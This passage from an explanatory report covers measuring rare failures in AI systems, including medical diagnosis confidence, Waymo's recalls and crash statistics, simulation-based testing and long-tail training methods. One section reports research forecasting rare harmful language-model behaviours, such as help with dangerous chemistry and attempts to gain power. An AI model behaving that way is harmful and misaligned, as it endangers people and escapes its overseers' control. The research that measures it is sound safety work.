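$$\text{accuracy on answered cases} \le \frac{pN}{cN} = \frac{p}{c},$$

and of course the accuracy can't exceed 100%. With 1,000 patients and a $p$ of 4.6%, the model has 46 correct diagnoses. If it answers 100 cases, at most 46% of those answers can be right. Better calibration can't raise this limit, because it changes which answers the model gives and not how many correct ones it has.

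Reaching 50% accuracy on a tenth of the cases therefore requires $p$ to be at least 5%. All eight small models fail this test on ultra-rare diseases, while two of the medical models and all three versions of DeepSeek V4 pass. The target is somewhat arbitrary. If a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top five counts as a success, only four of the small models fail.

A model can also fall far below its ceiling. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the 4.6% accuracy in the example, but the smallest group its stated confidence could single out was 92% of the cases, and its accuracy on that group was only 5%.

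### Is the leading answer right, or is every answer wrong?

Systems that rank candidates often use the top score for two decisions, whether the leading candidate is correct and whether the list contains a correct candidate at all. Jiang and colleagues show that these can need different signals. Consider three invented patients:

| | Best score | Second-best score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
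| Patient A | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| Patient B | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Patient C | 35 | 5 | 30 |

A and B have the same best score, but the leading disease is a much safer choice for B, because a second disease scores almost as high in A. The gap shows this difference, but it doesn't distinguish B from C, even though C's low scores may mean that no disease on the list fits.

Jiang and colleagues write the score of disease $d$ for patient $x$ as

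$$s(d \mid x) = b(x) + r(d \mid x),$$

where $b(x)$ is a level shared by every disease for that patient and $r$ is specific to the disease. Subtracting the second-best score from the best gives $r_1 - r_2$, and $b(x)$ cancels. Adding 55 points to both of C's scores would make them identical to B's without changing the gap.

$b(x)$ is worth keeping when it is high because the diseases on the list fit the patient well, since it is then the evidence needed to decide whether the list contains the answer. But it may also be high only because a doctor wrote a longer record, which would make the top score misleading.

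For ultra-rare diseases, the gap was much better than the top score at identifying correct answers. With the researchers' profile matcher, 81.0% of answers were correct in the tenth of cases with the largest gaps, compared with 45.8% in the tenth with the highest top scores. Subtracting an estimate of $b(x)$ from the top scores raised the 45.8% to 80.3%, which is good evidence that the shared level had caused the problem. With Exomiser, 29.0% of answers were correct in the tenth of cases selected by the gap, while too many cases tied on the top score for it to select a useful group.

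The medical test always included the correct disease, so the researchers studied missing answers with a program that searches for scientific abstracts relevant to a claim. The gap was again a better predictor than the top score of whether the first result was relevant (AUC 0.836 against 0.764). When they removed some of the relevant abstracts, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting whether any relevant abstract remained.

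They also proved that nobody can tell from the scores alone which signal is better. Two sets of cases can have identical scores and overall accuracy, yet the right answers may go with a high top score in one set and a large gap in the other. A hospital would need cases with known diagnoses to choose between the signals, and few exist for rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on a tenth of ultra-rare cases would take about 26,600 such cases.

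Relying on the gap also favours patients with detailed records. None of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings had a gap large enough for the system to endorse its answer. Yet the matcher was correct for 19.4% of them, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings.

### Do language models say when they don't know?

Jiang and colleagues also asked the language models to state a confidence for each diagnosis. On ultra-rare diseases, these confidences were far too high. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's were still usually higher for its correct answers than for its wrong ones (AUC 0.90), while some other models separated the two little better than chance. However, Qwen gave too few correct answers for selecting by confidence to help much.

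The larger models did better. Each version of DeepSeek V4 met the 50% target when it answered only the tenth of ultra-rare cases it was most confident about. Selecting cases by the model's confidence worked about as well as selecting them by the profile matcher's gap. So current evidence suggests that a strong model's confidence can help a doctor decide which rare diagnoses to take seriously, although the doctor shouldn't take the stated percentage literally.

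This study did not measure whether models decline to answer, which is different from stating low confidence. As Kalai and colleagues argued about hallucinations, most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers have little reason to train models to say it.

A separate detector could reject unusual requests before the model answers them. Barkley and colleagues used features from the language model Qwen3-4B to measure how far a user's request lay from those an assistant was built to handle. This measure separated requests inside and outside the assistant's scope with an AUC of 0.90, and a similar detector delayed the start of the model's answer by about 5 milliseconds. Such a detector would catch a request outside the assistant's subject, but it might miss a question about an obscure disease, which may look much like any other medical question.

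A system can also mislead people by declining to answer. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

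## How can safety be measured when dangerous events almost never happen?

A hospital or a car company can rely on a system only if someone has measured how often it fails, but rare failures provide few cases to count. Driverless taxis offer some of the best public evidence because they drive hundreds of millions of miles and their makers must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). This section uses Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, as its running example. Waymo owns its cars, so a "recall" usually means new software or new limits on where they drive.

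### Stopped buses, floods and closed lanes

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars began to break this rule. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The cars received 12 citations but hit nobody, and Waymo had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November.

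Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update. Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Federal crash investigators at the NTSB are examining incidents there from January 2026.

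On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. So a system can detect an unusual case and still respond wrongly. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high.

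A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left some Waymo cars stopped and blocking the road. According to Waymo, its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this first. The power cut led to so many requests at once that the replies came late.

Closed freeway lanes have been the hardest problem to fix. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The other rows come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

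| 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six drives past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updated the software on 6 November |
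| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped all freeway driving in the US |

California had banned Waymo from the state's freeways before the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. A second recall that month followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view.

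The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links Waymo's glitches to its expansion to 15 US cities. A fleet that drives twice as far should meet about twice as many rare situations and have about twice as many incidents, even if its software stays the same, so a growing number of incidents doesn't show that the cars are getting worse.

### What the crash record can show

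Waymo's driverless cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, according to September 2026 company figures reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the same difference as a percentage. Together, these figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance alone would move a count of 185 by only about 15% either way, so it can't explain the gap.

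TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

The smaller reduction may be the fairer one. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no one inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver, so empty miles lower Waymo's injury count without making its driving safer. Empty miles matter much less for a count of all crashes, or of injuries to pedestrians. Waymo's safety chief claimed in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving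 pedestrians than human drivers.

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The comparison also holds only for the places and weather in which Waymo chooses to drive. When it keeps its cars off roads that may flood, its record no longer includes those roads.

Crash counts also leave out some dangerous behaviour. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) lists passing school buses and blocking emergency crews as examples. In January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, *PE26001 Open Resume*, 2026). A count of injury crashes would include that case but not the car in Austin that drove on while a student was crossing, though the Austin case may be better evidence of whether the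 software can handle a school bus.

### The rule of three

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, by NHTSA's estimate. Suppose a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death. If its true death rate per mile is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a dangerous event has a small probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-pn}$. This chance falls to 5% when $pn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so a fleet with a rate above $3/n$ would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which says that if nothing has happened in $n$ trials, the rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

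Showing that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers requires $3/n$ to be no higher than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so $n$ must be at least 250 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, gives 275 million miles because it uses a slightly lower death rate of 1.09. Waymo's 271 million miles fall between the two figures.

But the rule works only for a record with no deaths, and a single one raises the requirement considerably:

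| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Miles needed to put that limit below 1.2 per 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 250 million |
| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 395 million |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 525 million |
| 3 | $7.8/n$ | 646 million |

The fleet's count has to include deaths that another driver caused, for example by speeding into a taxi waiting at a red light, because the human rate includes such deaths.

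Driving 250 million miles without a death would show only that a self-driving fleet is probably no deadlier than human drivers on average. Showing that its death rate is at least 80% lower would take 1.25 billion miles without a death. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8 billion miles to have that many.

### A fleet with one driver

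The rule of three assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same chance of disaster, but neither assumption is true of a driverless fleet.

Human drivers make their mistakes mostly independently, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a situation that causes an error in one car tends to cause errors in others nearby. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on the same day, as did all seven near San Francisco. The San Francisco power cut affected many cars at once for the same reason. If dangerous failures come in groups of seven, a clean record over $n$ miles limits the rate of groups to $3/n$ and the rate of failures to $21/n$. Showing that the cars match the human death rate would then take 1.75 billion clean miles instead of 250 million.

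The chance of disaster also changes with the software. The release that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses wasn't meant to change how they handled school buses, and the miles driven before it were no evidence about the new fault. Suppose a company makes an important change to its software after 240 million miles, then drives 30 million more without a death. The new miles alone show only that the death rate is below 10 per 100 million miles, a limit about eight times the human rate.

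Discarding the old miles seems too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. The company could instead count each old mile as a fraction $w$ of a new one. With $w = 0.5$, it has the equivalent of 150 million miles and a limit of 2 per 100 million. But choosing $w$ requires judging how much the change matters, and the September 2025 release shows how wrong that judgement can be.

Miles that self-driving cars log in Phoenix are good evidence about how they will handle ordinary traffic in Boston but poor evidence about how they will handle snow. For rare situations, the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. If a fleet drove 100 million miles but met only a few flooded roads, those miles would provide almost no evidence about how safely it handles floods.

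### One failure in a billion

Engineers of safety-critical systems often set a much stricter target than the human death rate. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired a study of machine learning in such systems for the US National Academies. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), he contrasts the 95% or 97% performance that satisfies many machine-learning researchers with the error rate of $10^{-9}$ that safety engineers would like.

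A failure rate needs a unit. If the rate is one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets it. To accumulate those hours, Waymo's 4,488 cars would have to drive day and night for about 76 years on unchanged software.

The committee recommends using backups instead of relying on a single component. Thomas Dietterich, one of its members, says a system should detect when a mistake is likely and switch to something more reliable. If two layers each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 900 million hours. Testing each layer separately takes 90,000 hours without a failure, which Waymo's fleet could drive in less than a day.

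This estimate depends almost entirely on the two layers failing independently. If 1% of the first layer's failures also defeat the second, both fail together once in 3 million hours, which is 300 times as often as if they failed independently. To show that the second layer misses fewer than 1 in 30,000 of the first layer's failures, a tester would need to try it on about 90,000 of them. The first layer fails once per 30,000 hours, so collecting that many failures on the road would take 2.7 billion hours. The backup therefore saves almost no testing unless someone can produce the failures artificially.

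Waymo has a second layer of this type. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, August 2026) describes a separate AI system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes that autumn, so some unusual situations probably get past both layers.

Pappas also notes that safety engineers restrict where a system operates, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways follows the first approach. It removes the danger immediately, but it also keeps the company from collecting evidence on real freeways about whether its next fix works.

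### Making the rare event common

Testers can avoid most of the waiting by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correcting for this. The method is called importance sampling. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ on real roads and $g(x)$ its probability in the simulator. For $n$ simulated trips $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{crash in } x_i\}\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

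Each simulated crash is weighted by the ratio $f/g$, so a crash in a situation that the simulator makes 5,000 times too common counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000, the driverless car crashes in 1% of these cases, and it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is one in a million trips. Simulating ordinary traffic would take 100 million trips to produce about 100 crashes. If the simulator instead makes a car cut in on half of all trips, 20,000 trips produce about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is

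$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{20{,}000} = \text{one in a million},$$

with a standard error of about 10%. The tester gets the same answer from a five-thousandth of the trips.

This example is easy because the tester already knows that cut-ins are the danger. In real traffic, a crash may require several drivers to do particular things in order. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to find these sequences. Reinforcement learning adjusts a program according to the results of its actions, but almost every moment of driving is uneventful, which makes it hard to learn from the few that matter. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The simulated cars learned when to make a dangerous move, and the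 weights corrected for how unlikely that move would be in natural traffic.

Researchers tested a real automated car on physical tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing would.

Checking such an estimate usually takes the enormous number of trials that the method is meant to avoid. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, could check theirs because they studied heatwaves in a simplified climate model that takes little computing power. They ran it 50,000 times to get the right answer. Then they ran only 400 simulations side by side, used an AI weather model to forecast which were heading for extreme heat, and repeatedly copied those and dropped others.

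Using an AI weather model to pick out promising simulations gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, with 400 simulations. Ordinary simulation with the same amount of computing was accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the reduction in computing reached a factor of more than 100, although one measure for France peaked at 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest heatwaves. On its own, the AI model gave wrong frequencies even for events expected once a decade.

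The method's results depend heavily on which simulations it copies. An older version copied whichever simulations were already hottest, and it found almost nothing beyond the once-in-a-century heatwave. This made it look as if heatwaves could not get any worse, and a tester without the 50,000 direct runs to check against might have believed it.

### What the simulator leaves out

Both importance sampling and the method of Feng and colleagues assume that the simulator contains the dangerous event. In the example above, suppose the car also meets a flooded road on 1 real trip in 100,000 and drives into the water half the time. The true accident rate is then six in a million, but a simulator without floods still gives one in a million, with the same 10% standard error. Running more simulations reduces the standard error, but the estimate still omits the five flood accidents per million trips.

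A simulator that includes floods must also get the water, the car's sensors and other drivers' reactions roughly right. Lancelin and colleagues similarly caution that their result doesn't show that heatwaves are as frequent in the simplified model as in reality.

Waymo tries to make its simulator realistic by letting the surrounding traffic react to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, the other cars carry on as before even if the driverless car swerves into their path. The company counts its simulated driving in tens of billions of miles and says this lets it discover some of the rarest events before meeting them on the road. That is plausible for vehicles that cut across several lanes, since the simulator can combine familiar movements in new ways. It is less plausible for something nobody thought to model, such as hundreds of cars asking remote staff for help at the same moment. (Developers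 also use simulated scenes as training data, which is a separate question from testing.)

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing happened. Testers can learn more by also recording how close each case came to disaster. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model may answer every question safely in a small test and still give someone dangerous chemical instructions in the course of a billion requests.

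For each test question, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ that the model responds in the harmful way. This probability differs between questions, even when it is far too small for the harmful response to show up in a handful of answers. They then study the questions with the highest probabilities and how the maximum grows as more questions are added. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that if each question is given a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, then among the riskiest questions the logarithm of the share scoring above a given threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. The researchers fit this line to a small sample and extend it.

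An invented example makes the formula easier to follow. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions typically has a $p$ of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. A straight line in $\psi$ means that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of questions | Exponent | Highest probability of harm |
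| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A test with 1,000 questions would almost certainly have shown no harmful answers, but a million questions would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on up to 1,000 times as many questions as in the sample, and the forecasts tracked what happened for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. This is impressive, but a long extrapolation is sensitive to small errors at the start. If the exponent for 1,000 questions had been 4.5 instead of 4, the forecast for a million would be 1.3% instead of 6.5%. Lancelin and colleagues found the same weakness when they applied extreme value theory to 400 simulated summers. The theory's range included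 the right answer, but for the rarest heatwaves it was up to four times as wide as their own method's range.

The forecast also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the sample, so it can account for an unlucky wording of a familiar kind of request but not for a new trick invented after the test. A new version of the model needs a new forecast.

### When 95% accuracy is nearly useless

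Companies also use AI to search their records for rare events. Waymo, for example, has an AI "critic" that looks for bad driving across millions of miles a week. Such a program needs testing too, and the usual tests can make it look much better than it is.

Suppose a program searches video clips for cars that illegally pass a stopped school bus. It flags 95% of the clips that show this and 5% of the clips that don't. As with the telling sign of a rare disease, a flag means less when the event is rarer:

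| Clips that show an illegal pass | Flagged clips that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

The program has an overall accuracy of 95% in every row. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of both kinds of clip gets the result in the first row, while a reviewer who uses it on ordinary traffic may get the result in the last. In that row, only 1.9% of flagged clips show an illegal pass, so the reviewer has to watch about 53 of them to find one. That could still be worthwhile if watching a clip takes ten seconds, but not if each flag means taking a car off the road.

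At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the program could wrongly flag only about 1 ordinary clip in 1,000 if half of its flags are to be correct. By the rule of three, showing this would take over 3,000 ordinary clips without a false alarm.

Testing on clips in their natural proportions corrects the false-alarm figure but includes too few real events to show reliably how many the program misses. Among 10,000 clips, only about 10 would show an illegal pass. If the program caught 9 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The sensible approach is to measure detection on extra clips of illegal passes, then use the real prevalence to calculate how often a flag is right. This is importance sampling again, with the same weakness, because the extra clips may leave out the difficult cases.

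*Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (2025), by Norén and colleagues, warns against test sets with unrealistic proportions of rare events or too few difficult positive cases. Its examples come from drug safety, where programs search reports of side effects for ones that involve pregnancy or duplicate an earlier report. The paper recommends statistics that account for how rare the events are, along with a structured examination of individual cases, which can reveal that a program catches only the obvious ones. A school-bus test built from police citations could also have too few difficult cases. Waymo found the first known incident behind its 2025 recall through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation for it.

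## Which changes to training help with rare cases?

The simplest way to give rare cases more influence on a model is to count each one more than once. Oversampling shows them to the model more often, while reweighting multiplies their loss by a constant. Both increase a rare class's share of the average loss, but neither adds information about the class.

*Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026) compared four ways of choosing training images. The data set had 100 classes of small photographs, with 500 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. When the network trained on random batches of 128 images, about 94% of the batches contained no images from the smallest class. Class-balanced sampling picks a class first and then an image from it, so each image in the smallest class appears about 22 times as often as it does with random batches.

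Balancing the classes throughout training lowered accuracy on common, moderately common and rare classes. Yuan attributes this to overfitting, because the network repeatedly sees the same few photographs of rare classes. Starting with random sampling and gradually moving to balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rare classes from 10.8% to 13.5%, with no measurable change in overall accuracy, which was about 40%. The gain appeared in all three repetitions, but the network still misclassified most images from rare classes.

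### Adjusting the scores

Logit adjustment, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, can correct a model after ordinary training. If class $y$ makes up a share $\pi_y$ of the training data and the model gives it the score $f_y(x)$, the adjusted score is

$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the scores of rare classes most.

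Suppose 99% of training cases are common and 1% are rare, and the model gives a new case a 10% chance of being rare. With $\tau = 1$, the adjustment divides each probability by the class's frequency. This gives $0.90/0.99 = 0.91$ for the common class and $0.10/0.01 = 10$ for the rare one, so the model now picks the rare class. With two classes, this is the same as lowering the threshold:

| $\tau$ | The model picks the rare class when its probability is above |
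| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% |

*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that the correction works only if the original probabilities are about right. If an overconfident model had given the same case a 0.01% chance of being rare instead of 10%, it would still pick the common class at $\tau = 1$. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions a second assumption, that the cases within each class look the same in training and in use. A few examples usually don't show everything a rare class can look like, and correcting for frequency doesn't fix that.

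Developers can also build the adjustment into training by adding $\beta \log n_y$ to each score, where $n_y$ is the number of training examples in the class, and leaving it out when they use the model. Because this term is smaller for rare classes, the network has to learn higher scores for them to compensate. In theory, $\beta = 1$ is right with unlimited data, but Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, found that another value gave better average accuracy across classes on most of the data sets they tried. Developers therefore have to tune $\beta$, which requires labelled examples of the rare classes.

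### Why reweighting can wear off

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many photographs the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings made no visible difference.

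A model with a single feature $x$ shows how this happens. Put a rare case at $x = 1$ and a common case at $x = -1$, and let the model answer "rare" when $ax + b$ is positive. If the rare case has weight $w$, then once the model gets both cases right by a wide margin, the total loss is about

$$w\,e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-(a-b)}.$$

For a given $a$, this is smallest when $b = \tfrac12 \ln w$, which puts the boundary between the classes at $x = -\ln w/(2a)$. With a weight of 256, the boundary moves as follows:

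| $a$ | Boundary |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.55 |
| 50 | −0.055 |
| 500 | −0.0055 |

Training can always lower the loss a little more by increasing $a$, so the boundary drifts back toward zero, where it would be without any weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

A penalty on large parameters, known as L2 regularisation, stops $a$ from growing and restored part of the weight's effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. But the result then also depends on the strength of the penalty, so a developer can't predict the effect of a weight of 256 from the weight alone. The effect also fades only in a network that can fit every training case. With a smaller model that has to make some errors, weighting will still improve accuracy on rare cases at the expense of common ones.

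### Balanced data, wrong probabilities

Counting each case of one class $k$ times during training multiplies a well-fitted model's odds for that class by $k$. For the invented disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, a developer would count each sick person 9,999 times to balance the sick and the healthy. A patient with the telling sign has a 0.9% chance of being ill, but the model would estimate 98.9%.

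Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of balancing the training data in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They fitted simple models to data from 2,695 women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 19% of them malignant. Without balancing, and with tumours classed as malignant at a predicted risk of 50% or more, the models caught about 30% of the malignant tumours in new patients and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Balancing the data raised the share of malignant tumours caught to around 70% and lowered the share of benign tumours cleared to around 76%. Keeping the original data and lowering the threshold to 19% had about the same effect.

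All the models ranked patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. However, the models trained on balanced data overestimated the odds of cancer about fourfold, so a woman with a 20% chance would get an estimate of about 50%. If doctors operated only on women whose estimated risk was above 30%, using these models would be worse than operating on nobody, by the study's measure of benefits and harms.

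Recalibration can repair the damage that balancing does to a model's predicted probabilities. *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* tested models that predict whether stroke patients will reach hospital late. Balancing with SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones, worsened a model's Brier score at a second hospital from 0.122 to 0.180. Recalibrating the model on that hospital's own patients brought the score back to 0.123.

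Both results come from logistic regression, a simple type of model, and balancing may help other types more. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* cites a study in which a combination of resampling methods improved the detection of rare deaths after surgery. But for anyone who only wants to catch more cases, moving the threshold is a better first step, since it requires no retraining and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

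Class weights also don't help with unusual versions of common classes. A raccoon photographed by day has the same label as one photographed at night, so both get the same weight. Weights can't help with a class that has no training examples either.

### Training for the worst-off group

To help an unusual version of a common class, developers can change what training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

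$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training cases in group $g$. In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The program keeps a weight for each group, raises it while the group's loss is high, and uses it to scale the group's training steps. Ordinary reweighting fixes the weights in advance, usually by group size, although a small group may be easy and a large one hard.

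With tuned settings, accuracy on new images was as follows. In the third task, the model must decide whether one sentence agrees with or contradicts another, and it can use words like "never" as a shortcut to "contradicts".

| | Ordinary training | Small groups upweighted | Worst-group training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
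| Hair colour, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Hair colour, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Sentence pairs, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| Sentence pairs, average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

These are large gains, but the loss of accuracy on common cases is larger than it looks. The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training data, so where birds and backgrounds match as often as they did in training, the error rate would more than double, from 3.0% to 6.5%. Worst-group training is worthwhile if exceptions are more common in use than in training, or if errors on them are much more serious than errors on common cases.

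The method also needs strong regularisation. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so there is no worst group left to improve. With the usual settings, worst-group training didn't help on the hair-colour task, where accuracy on the worst group stayed at 41.1%. Adding a much stronger L2 penalty raised it to 86.7%. The same kind of penalty hurt ordinary training on Waterbirds, which then got only 21.3% of the worst group right, because the network could no longer fit every image and the exceptions counted for little in the average loss.

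Sagawa and colleagues improved the Waterbirds result further by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. This gives small groups extra priority, because their training accuracy is a poorer guide to their accuracy on new images. The constant $C$ has to be chosen carefully, since at $C = 4$ the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

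These methods all require a group label for every training case. A hospital that hasn't noticed the chest-drain shortcut won't know to label patients by whether they have a drain.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe a method that needs less computation. They first took a network trained on the usual Waterbirds images and tested it on birds against a plain grey background, where its accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer, which turns features into an answer, gave the background too much weight.

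The researchers trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group and left the rest of the network unchanged. This can take only minutes on a single chip.

| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
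| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Only the small set needs group labels, which makes the method much more practical for a hospital. A radiologist could label a few hundred X-rays for chest drains but not a hundred thousand.

Retraining the last layer fails when the earlier layers haven't learned the real feature. In one artificial test, each image stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the right answer, the network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to classify them well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve results for the group the model handles worst, but leaves the model prone to using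 shortcuts.

### Searching the logs for failures

Reweighting and worst-group training both tend to improve performance on rare cases but worsen it on common ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry*, note that adding outside data has eased this trade-off, but that such data are often unavailable, for instance when medical records are private. Carmakers can get extra data more easily, because their fleets record far more driving than anyone could review.

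Mobileye has described two tools for making use of such recordings. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give their training goal as

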